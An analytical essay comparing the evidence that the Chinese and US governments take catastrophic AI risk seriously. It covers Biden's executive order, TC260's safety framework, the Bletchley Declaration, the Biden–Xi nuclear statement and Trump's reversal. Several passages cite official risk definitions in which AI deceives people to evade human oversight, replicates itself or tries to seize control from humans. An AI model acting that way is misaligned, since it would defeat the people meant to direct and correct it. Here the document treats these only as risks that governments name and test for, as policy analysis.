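# Chinese and US government concern about catastrophic AI risk: how the evidence compares

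## What is being claimed, and what would count as evidence of official concern?

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that artificial intelligence causes mass death or comparable damage through misuse, accident or loss of human control. The United States and China lead in developing AI, so how seriously their governments take that risk matters to everyone else. Analysts disagree most about China. Some see real and growing concern in its leaders' speeches, technical standards and new institutions. Others argue that the party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the state organs it directs) wants to develop AI quickly, worries mainly about losing power, and has handled dangerous technology badly before.

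Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 and turned federal policy towards American dominance in AI. Some analysts now hold that, judged by the same standards, the evidence of official concern is no weaker for China than for the United States (the symmetry argument).

Much American policy depends on whether the Chinese government is concerned about catastrophic AI risk. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control; it can do so only if China slows down too; China will not; so America cannot. People who used this argument to defend American strategy often began by telling him they were not experts on China. Whether China will slow down is also a separate question from whether its government is concerned. Either government can fear the technology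 and still race ahead because it fears its rival more.

### The people in the dispute

Two organisations have done the most to collect signs of Chinese concern. One is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from April, revised in July, gathers quotations to show that Chinese officials and prominent scholars want to coordinate with other countries. The July edition opens with President Xi Jinping's call that month for measures "to forestall loss of control".

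That edition has twelve entries. Seven record statements or signatures by the Chinese government, one describes China's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes, and four give the views of individual scholars. All seven government entries come from international settings, such as Davos, the United Nations, a meeting with President Biden or the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The April edition also included one text that the Party leadership wrote for domestic use, a Central Committee decision of July 2024 quoted via *The Economist*, but the July edition omits it. This selection suits a memo about China's willingness to talk to foreigners, but it provides little evidence of how worried Chinese leaders are among themselves.

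The other collector is Concordia AI, a Beijing-based research and advisory group. In a 2025 op-ed for *Time*, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, its founder, Brian Tse, argued against a view he finds common in American policy circles: "China doesn't care about AI safety—so why should we?" His evidence includes a Politburo study session, the removal of more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market, and a doubling of technical papers on frontier safety, meaning the safety of the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The papers are evidence about researchers rather than officials, and the removals may have had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Concordia also reports contrary evidence. *AI Safety in China #24* describes a state-affiliated think tank that acknowledged the risk of losing control of advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority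 because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, took the opposite view in *Foreign Affairs* in May 2023. CNAS's *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023) starts from Chernobyl, where a flawed reactor, repeated operator errors and what they call authoritarian crisis bungling produced the worst nuclear disaster of the Cold War while the world was watching the arms race. They argue that Beijing's haste has invited disaster before. The subtitle of *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI* gives their policy conclusion that restricting chips for China may make an AI disaster less likely. Later CNAS work added that the Party censors news of accidents and that countries slightly behind in a race tend to accept the greatest risks. The emphasis had shifted by June 2026,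 when CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) traced the gravest risks of Chinese models to the political system that builds and deploys them, and treated those risks chiefly as threats to American security.

The collectors and the critics are answering different questions. Drexel and Kelley ask whether a catastrophe is likely to start in China, while MIRI asks whether Chinese officials would negotiate. Both sides could be right, because a government could be sincerely worried and eager to negotiate but still bad at preventing accidents. Official concern is a third question, which covers whether officials believe the danger is real, how high they rank it, and how confident they are that they could deal with it. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a report by Lily Kuo of *The New York Times*, suggests that confidence may explain much of the apparent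 calm. Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and arresting those responsible. An official who thinks that way may accept that AI can go wrong without worrying about it. The economist Noah Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, presumably has this attitude in mind when he writes that someone needs to make China "properly scared". He says the same of sceptics in general.

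Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, takes a position between the two camps. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, found "mounting evidence" that China shared the concern about extreme risks. He traced the concern from elite scientists around 2020 to government documents by 2023 and 2024. He thought the evidence about the top leaders was mixed, and judged that they worried at least as much about falling further behind the United States. When American AI executives called for slower development in 2026, China's foreign ministry and state media responded with scorn. But Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that Chinese technologists and policy advisers were sceptical of the idea but did not reject it, much as in the United States. Some influential advisers told them privately of growing concern.

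### Three versions of the symmetry argument

People who say that China is "as worried as" the United States can mean quite different things, and evidence that refutes one version of the claim may not refute another.

The boldest claim is parity, that the Chinese evidence is, without qualification, at least as strong as the American. Tse comes close to it when he suggests that Chinese leaders have a lesson to teach America's AI enthusiasts. Some people held a form of it before Trump's return. Advisor Perspectives' *Where the US and China Can Find Common Ground on AI* (2024), a September column, contrasted Chinese regulators with a stark absence of federal action and advised American ones to "take a leaf out of China's playbook". But the column praised China for laws aimed at known risks and treated the far-off existential ones as work still to do. Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety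 in China* (2024), a May podcast with Tse and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng, made the milder claim that the Chinese government was "well-aware" of AI's risks. That claim is about China alone, so one can accept it and still think Washington was doing more.

The turning-point claim is that the evidence became comparable only after January 2025. *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026), a *New York* magazine article, says that America's about-face under Trump left "a void of conscience", which China was happy to fill. Testing this claim requires comparing the two countries at the end of 2024 and again now, and the claim is false if the evidence for China was already as strong at the earlier date. Chinese concern may have risen or American concern may have fallen, and if it was mostly the latter, "at least as strong" describes two weak records. The same article notes that California, Illinois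 and New York have passed laws requiring leading developers to disclose how they test for catastrophic risks. Whether those laws count as evidence of US government concern depends on whether state governments are included.

The same-test claim is only about method. An analyst must apply the same standard to Washington as to Beijing, whatever the result. Someone can hold this and still conclude that China's record is much weaker. Akash Wasil and Tim Durgin (2024) took a similar approach in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, which compiles public statements from both countries. They began with the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) and used it to find further search terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They favoured statements by officials and the senior academics who advise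 them, then did much the same for the United States. In both countries they found people who acknowledged runaway self-improvement and loss of control as dangers.

The limits of that exercise apply to every list of quotations, including MIRI's. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risk, so they were bound to find some, and their search could not show how common such statements were or what officials said in private. They call their method subjective. The comparison still supports a modest but useful claim, that the subject had come up in both capitals by 2024.

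### Misuse, loss of control and *anquan*

Misuse risk is the risk that people use AI to cause grave harm. US senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King warned of this risk in 2024, saying that very powerful AI might help adversaries or terrorists develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. An accident may do great damage while people are still in control, as the operators at Chernobyl nominally were. The Bletchley Declaration, which the United States, China and 27 other parties signed in Britain in 2023, mentions both "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control".

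The distinction between misuse and loss of control matters because a government may worry about one and not the other. Misuse is a familiar kind of threat to any security service because it involves an enemy. To worry about loss of control, officials have to accept the stranger idea that the technology itself could be dangerous.

Chinese sources are also hard to interpret because the word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". As Sheehan explains, it can refer to the extreme risks that Western researchers discuss under "AI safety", to ordinary cybersecurity, or to keeping politically sensitive content off the internet. A phrase such as "AI *anquan* supervision" therefore proves little out of context. A single document can address several of these meanings. Wasil and Durgin quote a 2024 text in which TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, told providers to treat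 with caution any model able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. In the same text, the committee told them to suspend users who entered illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row.

Sheehan's analysis of the Central Committee's 2024 decision, which called for an oversight system for AI *anquan*, is a good model of how to interpret the word. He noted that the clause appeared in a passage on public safety, after food and drugs and near biosecurity and disaster relief, while a separate section dealt with AI-generated content. So the clause was about large-scale threats to the public, but this did not show that the leadership had loss of control in mind. An official explainer discussed jobs, privacy and international norms, though an article in the *People's Daily* came closer to the Western sense of the term. *The Economist*, in the passage that MIRI's April memo quotes,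 read the same clause as Xi's clearest signal yet that he took the "doomers'" concerns seriously. Sheehan's more cautious reading looks better supported.

"Human control" is equally ambiguous. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, points out that Xi's call for AI to stay under human control raises the question of whose control. Lee thinks the party-state's immediate fear is that AI will weaken its control over information and social order. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke makes a similar point in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), writing that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart.

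American terms can also mislead. In 2026 the Trump administration began to call AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, so a US-China "SI dialogue" may not be about machines that surpass people. When American officials speak of the "national security risks" of AI, they often mean the risks of Chinese AI, which is a fear of a rival. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University lists clarifying terms among the subjects of unofficial talks between specialists from both countries, alongside loss of control and AI-assisted biology.

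### Who speaks for each government

In the United States, the president's statements matter most for federal policy. The agencies come next, chiefly the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Commerce Department, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, until 2025 the US AI Safety Institute). Congress can pass laws over the president's objection if the majority is large enough, and its members speak for themselves. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman, told an interviewer in 2024 that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too much to ignore. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that AI companies can regulate themselves and that a moratorium would give China the advantage, according to a Reuters report cited in Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, in the state-run *Global Times*. Neither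 man was speaking for the US government as a whole. The states also make laws, and the three disclosure laws bind companies whether or not the White House approves.

China has no such independent powers. Every institution answers to the same Party centre, meaning Xi, the Politburo and the Central Committee, but officials below it have competing priorities. Lee writes that the Ministry of State Security and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and AI services, favour control. The state planners and the industry ministry, whose task is to spread AI through the economy, favour speed. Lee concedes that the camps overlap. The foreign ministry speaks mainly to foreigners. Bodies like TC260, which writes standards under CAC guidance, draw people from several institutions. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that a scientist from Shanghai AI Lab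 chairs TC260's AI safety working group, and that his deputies include people from the police ministry's research institute and from CAICT, a think tank and testing body under the industry ministry.

A standards committee's document is therefore good evidence of what Chinese experts think and weaker evidence of what Xi thinks. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, treat TC260's framework as an account of how technical experts and policy advisers understand the risks. Experts' ideas do sometimes reach the leadership. Sheehan found the demand that AI stay under human control in a 2021 text from a science ministry's expert committee, which was not binding and represented one ministry at most. In October 2023 Xi used nearly the same words in his Global AI Governance Initiative, and the phrase became Party policy. As evidence of Xi's views, Party journals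 fall between expert documents and his own statements. When *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned in November 2026 that AI might threaten human survival, Sheehan called it the strongest such language in an outlet that authoritative. But jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, notes that some may take it as the journal's own view.

Scientists are the hardest case in deciding whose concern counts as official. MIRI's memos rely heavily on Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who has warned the UN Security Council about human extinction. One reason to include people like him is that, as Sheehan observes, Chinese academics have more say in policy than American ones, and company executives have less. But of the five American statements on safety that Wasil and Durgin reproduce, two are Senate testimony from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic,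 and Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal. An analyst who attributes Yi Zeng's fears to Beijing should therefore also attribute Amodei's to Washington. It is cleaner to attribute neither man's views to his government, and to ask what officials did with the advice.

### Five tests

Five questions, put to both governments alike, do most of the work of sorting strong evidence from weak.

1. Who is speaking, and to whom? A president or general secretary outranks a ministry, and an instruction to subordinates says more than a speech to visiting diplomats. Officials have to act on the instruction.

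2. Does the speaker name a catastrophic risk? "Safe and reliable AI" does not pass. Engineered pathogens, mass-casualty cyberattacks or AI that escapes control do. Sheehan notes that senior Chinese leaders used the formula "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" for years when the context pointed to national control over the technology.

3. Does the text bind anyone? A law with penalties does, and so does a licensing rule. Declarations, voluntary commitments and most standards do not, or not by themselves. The Bletchley Declaration placed no new requirements on those who signed it.

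4. Has some public body the staff, the access to models and the legal power to act? In 2024 Sheehan said that a Chinese counterpart to the British and American safety institutes would be a stronger signal than further documents. China launched one in February 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Carnegie Endowment (2025) researchers called it a victory for a group of policy entrepreneurs who had long warned of catastrophe, and then asked whether top leaders would engage with it and whether concrete commitments would follow. Founding an institute settles less than one might hope, and the same caution applies to CAISI.

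5. Did the government give anything up? It might have accepted slower growth, forgone a military advantage, angered a powerful industry or let foreigners inspect what it would sooner hide.

Evidence can do well on one test and badly on another. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay on AI risk in September 2026 in a journal affiliated with the CAC. The essay ranks high for speaker and audience, since the head of the security service was writing for Chinese specialists. It does less well on naming catastrophic risk, because by Lee's account Chen began with hostile propaganda and social unrest. California's law names catastrophic risk and binds developers, but it is not evidence of the president's views.

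### Costly signals and the arithmetic of evidence

The fifth test deserves the most weight because it looks for costly signals, which are statements or acts that require a government to give something up and are therefore unlikely unless it means them. *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan 2026) applies this idea to China's climate policy. China imports more oil and gas than any other country, so a wish for energy security would explain its solar panels and electric cars even if nobody in Beijing cared about the climate. But it would not explain China's enormous effort to move away from coal, which the country has in abundance. Chan infers a sincere belief in climate change mainly from that effort. Cleaner city air is also a reason to burn less coal, however, so a costly act is strong evidence of a belief only if it is also hard to explain in any other way.

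Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Let W stand for "the government is seriously worried about catastrophic AI risk", N for "it is not", and E for some piece of evidence. In its odds form the rule is:

$$\frac{P(W\mid E)}{P(N\mid E)}=\frac{P(W)}{P(N)}\times\frac{P(E\mid W)}{P(E\mid N)}$$

The odds that a government is worried, after seeing the evidence, equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the government is worried, divided by its probability if the government is not. Evidence that is equally likely in both cases has a ratio of one, so it doesn't change the odds.

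Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a government is concerned about catastrophic AI risk. The government may give a speech to a foreign audience about the dangers of AI, and it may impose a restriction that seriously harms its own AI industry. The probabilities below are illustrative; nobody has measured them.

| What the observer sees | Probability if worried | Probability if not worried | Likelihood ratio | Chance of worry afterwards |
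|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speech | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 55% |
| The costly restriction | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10 | 91% |
| No speech | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 29% |
| No costly restriction | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 45% |

A worried government would very probably give the speech. But an unworried one would probably give it too, to keep its seat in international talks or to look responsible beside a rival, so the speech raises the observer's estimate that the government is worried only from 50 to 55 per cent. Sheehan had this kind of doubt about Bletchley, because Chinese officials feared exclusion from global AI governance and had reason to sign whether or not they shared the alarm. Even a worried government would impose the restriction only one time in five, but it is ten times as likely to do so as an unworried one, so the restriction raises the estimate from 50 to 91 per cent.

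The lower rows are easier to overlook. Failing to impose a burdensome restriction is only weak evidence that a government is unconcerned, because most worried governments would also hold back. Refusing to express concern is stronger evidence, because doing so is easy enough that its absence needs explaining. This applies to any government that stops talking about catastrophic risk or removes the subject from its documents.

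A long list of statements can be weaker evidence than it looks, because the statements are seldom independent. Ten independent speeches, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would together multiply the odds by about six. But once a leader has approved a phrase, ministers and ambassadors repeat it whether they are worried or not, so the later speeches have ratios close to one. Much of MIRI's collection probably adds little to the evidence from its two or three best items.

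The same words can carry different weight as evidence in the two countries, even when both governments are held to the same standard. A call for human control carries little political risk for Xi, since it also suits a Party that intends to control AI. Trump has called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy", so a member of his cabinet who publicly warned of losing control of it would be taking a risk. Even a speech by that person would be fairly strong evidence of concern, and silence would be weaker evidence of unconcern than the table suggests.

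## Which government had the stronger record at the end of 2024?

The US government had the stronger record at the end of 2024, although neither government had given up much for the sake of caution. The difference came mostly from what President Biden had done in the previous fourteen months. He had named weapons of mass destruction and escape from human control as risks in an order that placed duties on companies, and a new federal institute had arranged to test their models. Xi Jinping had endorsed human control of AI in general terms, and the Party leadership had asked for an oversight system, but they left a standards committee to specify what might go wrong.

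### Biden's order and the institute

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal departments. It can bind private companies only where an existing law gives the president that power. Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), on 30 October. A small part of the order deals with catastrophic risk. Its eight guiding principles also cover competition, jobs, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy, and its opening list of harms starts with fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation.

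The part about catastrophe begins by defining a "dual-use foundation model" as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden's three examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. A model met the definition even if the company added safeguards to it.

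Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing such models or planned to. The companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the finished model and how they protected it from theft, and hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until the government published its own testing guidance, the reports had to include any tests a company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities or self-replication.

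Nobody can be sure before training whether a model will have these abilities, so the order used computing power as a stand-in. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. The two main figures fit together:

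$$\frac{10^{26}\ \text{operations}}{10^{20}\ \text{operations per second}}=10^{6}\ \text{seconds}\approx 11.6\ \text{days}$$

A cluster that just met the reporting threshold for clusters could therefore train a model that just met the threshold for models in about twelve days at its theoretical top speed, or in several weeks at realistic speeds. By most outside estimates, no model on the market in October 2023 had used that much computing power. The rule was aimed at the next generation of models and placed no burden on existing products.

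The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Using it made the reporting duty binding without a vote in Congress. But the duty was only to inform, and the reporting provisions did not allow the Commerce Department to halt a training run or refuse a release.

The department also set up the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023, inside the federal standards agency, to test advanced models. By the following autumn, the institute had voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to evaluate their models before and after release, FedScoop reported.

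Biden gave the institute a larger role on 24 October 2024 in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), a directive to his security agencies. The institute had 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". The tests would examine whether a model could aid cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts on its own, or automate the building of other models able to do these things. The National Security Agency had 120 days to develop classified tests of cyber abilities. The Energy Department, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, had the same time to work on tests for nuclear and radiological risks. Biden at first asked only for a roadmap for classified tests of chemical and biological threats.

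The memorandum's 120-day deadline fell on 21 February 2025 and its 180-day deadline on 22 April, both after Biden had left office. At the end of 2024, the memorandum was good evidence of what Biden wanted, since he was instructing his own officials, but weak evidence of what they could do.

Biden's plan was also meant to keep the United States ahead. He warned that a slow government risked "losing ground to strategic competitors", and he ordered officials to streamline permits for AI data centres. Sheehan describes a similar mix of safety concern and ambition in Beijing, where policy advisers like to invoke a Party phrase that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. If this ambition is a reason to doubt Chinese sincerity, it is also a reason to doubt Biden's.

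### What Chinese leaders and experts had put in writing

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative to a foreign audience twelve days before Biden signed his order. He was giving a keynote speech to the Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of governments connected with China's overseas infrastructure programme (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). Five days after the speech, China's ambassador to the United Nations asked the Secretary-General to circulate the text (Zhang, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

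In the best-known clause of its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asks research and development bodies to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The same sentence covers explainable models and accurate data, with no explanation of how people might lose control. Elsewhere, the ministry warns of misuse by terrorists and organised criminals without saying what they might do with AI. Much of the rest is about what China wants from other countries: an equal right to develop AI, an end to restrictions on the supply chain, and a larger role for the UN. The ministry also asks countries to share AI technologies on open-source terms, which is hard to reconcile with its warning about terrorists because nobody can recall a model once it is public.

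The Third Plenum resolution of July 2024 is better evidence, because the CPC Central Committee wrote it to direct the party-state's own work. Plenums of this kind set economic and social policy about once every five years. In the *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024), the committee told officials to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates this more literally as an AI safety "supervision and regulation system", which sounds more like law.

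The instruction takes up half a sentence, and the other half is about cybersecurity. ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum* describes the whole decision as 50 pages long, with 300 reform measures, all due by 2029. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) treats the clause as a sign that AI safety had moved rapidly up the Party's agenda, but notes that commentators had found few specifics in the document as a whole. Both observations seem right, because the leadership had put the subject on a list that officials must work through but had not named the risks, the responsible ministry or a date earlier than 2029.

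TC260 gave more detail in its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (September 2024). The committee's experts listed the risk that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and attempt "to seize control from humans". This is starker than Biden's definition, which goes no further than evading oversight.

TC260's passage on weapons looks borrowed from Biden's order. The order described models that make it easier "for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, or use" weapons of mass destruction. TC260 warned of AI that makes it easier "for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, and use" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Both texts then turn to the automatic discovery of software flaws and to attacks on "a wide range of potential targets". The drafters in Beijing had almost certainly read the American order. The match shows that Chinese experts thought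 the American list worth adopting, but it is weaker evidence of how worried they were, because copying a sentence takes little effort. TC260's passage on losing control is better evidence of their concern, because the order has no similar wording to copy.

TC260 proposed remedies much weaker than the danger it described. It listed loss of control under "ethical risks", after discrimination and the disruption of traditional social order. The technical measures for that group were filters against discrimination and emergency controls for AI in government, infrastructure and public safety, which would be little help to developers who found a model seeking power. The committee gave more practical advice on weapons, recommending that sensitive weapons data be kept out of training sets and that AI systems' users and uses be traceable. It also proposed registering systems above "a certain threshold"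 of computing and reasoning capacity. This resembles the American rule, but the committee gave no number and its framework was only guidance. It included foreign export restrictions that disrupt the supply of chips among AI's safety risks, which shows how broad the word *anquan* is.

### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

Both governments also signed the non-binding Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, to which China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and former AI researcher. According to the UK government, the signatories agreed that frontier AI had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and were particularly concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

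At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The United States signed it but China did not, though the Chinese developer Zhipu AI joined the safety pledges that companies made at the summit.

On 14 May, a week before Seoul, the two governments met in Geneva for their first official talks on AI, though neither sent a minister. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, an acting special envoy at the State Department, led the American delegation, which included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, co-chaired for China, with a broad delegation from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission,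 the CAC and the Party's foreign affairs office.

Afterwards each side published a summary. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) described a "candid and constructive" discussion in which the Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". In the Chinese summary, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's readout*, officials asked that the UN take the leading role and protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. Both summaries referred to AI's risks, but neither mentioned engineered pathogens or loss of control, and each was most specific when complaining about the other government. Geopolitechs saw very limited consensus and no material outcome. The talks showed that both governments were willing to meet about AI's risks but revealed little about what either feared.

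Biden and Xi went further when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The official Chinese summary made the same point, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *Biden, Xi agree to 'no AI control over nuclear weapons'* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024).

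The leaders' statement on nuclear weapons is the best evidence of concern among everything the two governments accepted jointly. Both leaders spoke for themselves, and nuclear war is a catastrophe by any definition. But the promise was easy to make, because a leader who controls a nuclear arsenal has no wish to hand that power to software, whatever he thinks of AI in general. The statement provided for no inspection, and it covered only the decision to use the weapons, so either military could still use AI to detect an attack or recommend a response.

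### Two comparisons of what each side wrote

Wasil and Durgin found differences between the two countries as well as shared fears. The Chinese material repeatedly mentioned political speech, including content that might "incite the subversion of state power". The American material included plans for the AI Safety Institute to develop the science of testing and lead an international network. China had not announced an institute of its own and was not part of that network.

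Their list also shows how little of the concern came from the top of either government, since it includes no statement by a president, a minister or a Party leader. Of the seven Chinese statements on safety, four are by academics and three come from a single TC260 standard. Only one of those three is about models that might deceive people or copy themselves; the others deal with forbidden content. Of the five American statements, two are by expert witnesses and three are by members of Congress.

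Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made a more systematic comparison in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. They gathered 44 documents in April 2024, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American, and read them line by line in the original languages. They labelled each relevant passage by the risk or policy it discussed, which produced 430 quotations. Two of the researchers then independently graded the countries' agreement on each topic as strong, moderate or weak. The team left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country told its own people, a choice that suits the question of official concern well.

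Siddiqui and colleagues rated the agreement as moderate on AI's dangerous capabilities, meaning those that could threaten national security on a large scale. Both sides discussed chemical and biological weapons, but the Americans did so more often. A TC260 standard mentioned such weapons in 2024, but the committee removed the reference from a later draft. Chinese documents also expressed concern about self-replication and escape from human oversight, but this was "undeniably a much more widely discussed issue in the U.S."

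They also found that the two countries tested for different things. CAICT included hazardous chemicals among more than 20 items in its safety benchmark, and originally classed them as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. Such a test checks whether a model produces forbidden text. Biden's order focused on how much a model would add to what a would-be weapon maker could already find on the internet. A model that passed the first kind of test might still greatly help someone build a weapon.

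The study has two weaknesses as a guide to the end of 2024. First, its American and Chinese quotations come from different mixes of sources. Executive-branch documents supplied 161 of the 189 American quotations, while companies supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese ones and Party or state bodies only 82. Many of the American quotations came from Biden's order, so the finding about self-replication depends heavily on that one text. Second, the researchers collected their documents before the Third Plenum, Framework 1.0 and Biden's memorandum. TC260's warning about AI seizing control would have strengthened the Chinese side on the point where the study found it weakest.

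### The five tests applied

| Test | United States | China | Stronger record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker and audience | The president, to his own departments | The Central Committee, to the party-state; Xi, to foreign governments | About even |
| Named catastrophic risk | Weapons and evasion of control, in a presidential order | Weapons and loss of control, in a committee's guidance | United States |
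| Binding force | Reporting duty for the largest models | Filing rules concerned with content | United States |
| Capacity to act | A testing institute with two voluntary agreements | Several labs, some of them state-affiliated | United States |
| Something given up | Very little | Very little | Neither |

A Central Committee decision carries at least as much authority in China as an executive order does in the United States, and officials at every level have to study it. This supports the first result, though it may seem generous to China. But China's leaders were least specific in their most authoritative statements. Attributing a fear of rogue AI to Xi in 2024 requires inferring it from the views of TC260's experts. No such inference is needed for Biden, because he signed the definition.

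China was weak on the third test because its filing rules for algorithms were not written with catastrophic risks in mind. Those rules already required companies whose algorithms could sway public opinion to file them with the CAC, along with security assessments, and no federal rule in the United States was comparable. Sheehan found that the first of the rules, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, were meant to stop politically sensitive content and protect citizens' economic and social rights. They gave Chinese officials tools they could later use on catastrophic risks. The American reporting duty in 2024 was much narrower than the Chinese filing rules, but it was written with those risks in mind.

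The American reporting duty required only paperwork from companies, and Biden promised to address AI's risks "without unduly reducing its benefits". He repeatedly tightened controls on chip exports to China, which cost American chipmakers sales. But a wish to stay ahead of China explains those controls without any fear of catastrophe, so they are weak evidence of such fear.

The parity claim is therefore wrong for 2024. The turning-point claim meets its first requirement, because the evidence for China was clearly weaker at the earlier date. The American lead was easy to lose because it was almost entirely the work of one president, and Congress had enacted no comparable duty. The Third Plenum's half-sentence is an instruction to Chinese officials that runs until 2029, but Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research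 Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

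## What has the US government said about catastrophic AI risk since January 2025?

Since January 2025, American officials have continued to warn that people might use AI to mount cyberattacks or build weapons, and in 2026 cyberattacks became the greater concern of the two. They have said far less about AI escaping human control, and President Trump has ridiculed people who fear it. The worry they voice most often is that China will win the AI race.

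### Trump's first order and Vance in Paris

Trump revoked Biden's order, ending the reporting requirement for the largest models and withdrawing the clearest statement an American president had signed about AI evading human oversight.

On 23 January 2025 Trump signed a replacement for Biden's order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". O'Brien and Parvini (2025), reporting for the Associated Press, quoted his complaint that earlier policies "act as barriers to American AI innovation". The only fault he named in AI systems was bias, which he described as ideological or socially engineered. In a passage reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, he told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, suspend or rescind whatever conflicted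 with the new policy, and write an action plan within 180 days.

The new order was short and left the detail to the plan, so its omission of weapons and loss of control is weak evidence of the administration's views. The revocation is stronger evidence, because Trump could have removed only Biden's provisions on bias and civil rights and kept the reports on dangerous models, but he revoked the whole order. Still, his stated objection was that the rules burdened industry, and he did not claim that the dangers were imaginary.

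Vice President JD Vance spoke on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to the Bletchley and Seoul summits. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which had been the title of the conference a couple of years before. The future of AI, he said, was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He suspected that large companies asked for safety rules to keep out competitors. The dangers he described came from authoritarian governments, which he accused of using AI for censorship, surveillance and military gain. He acknowledged that some safety concerns were legitimate but did not say which.

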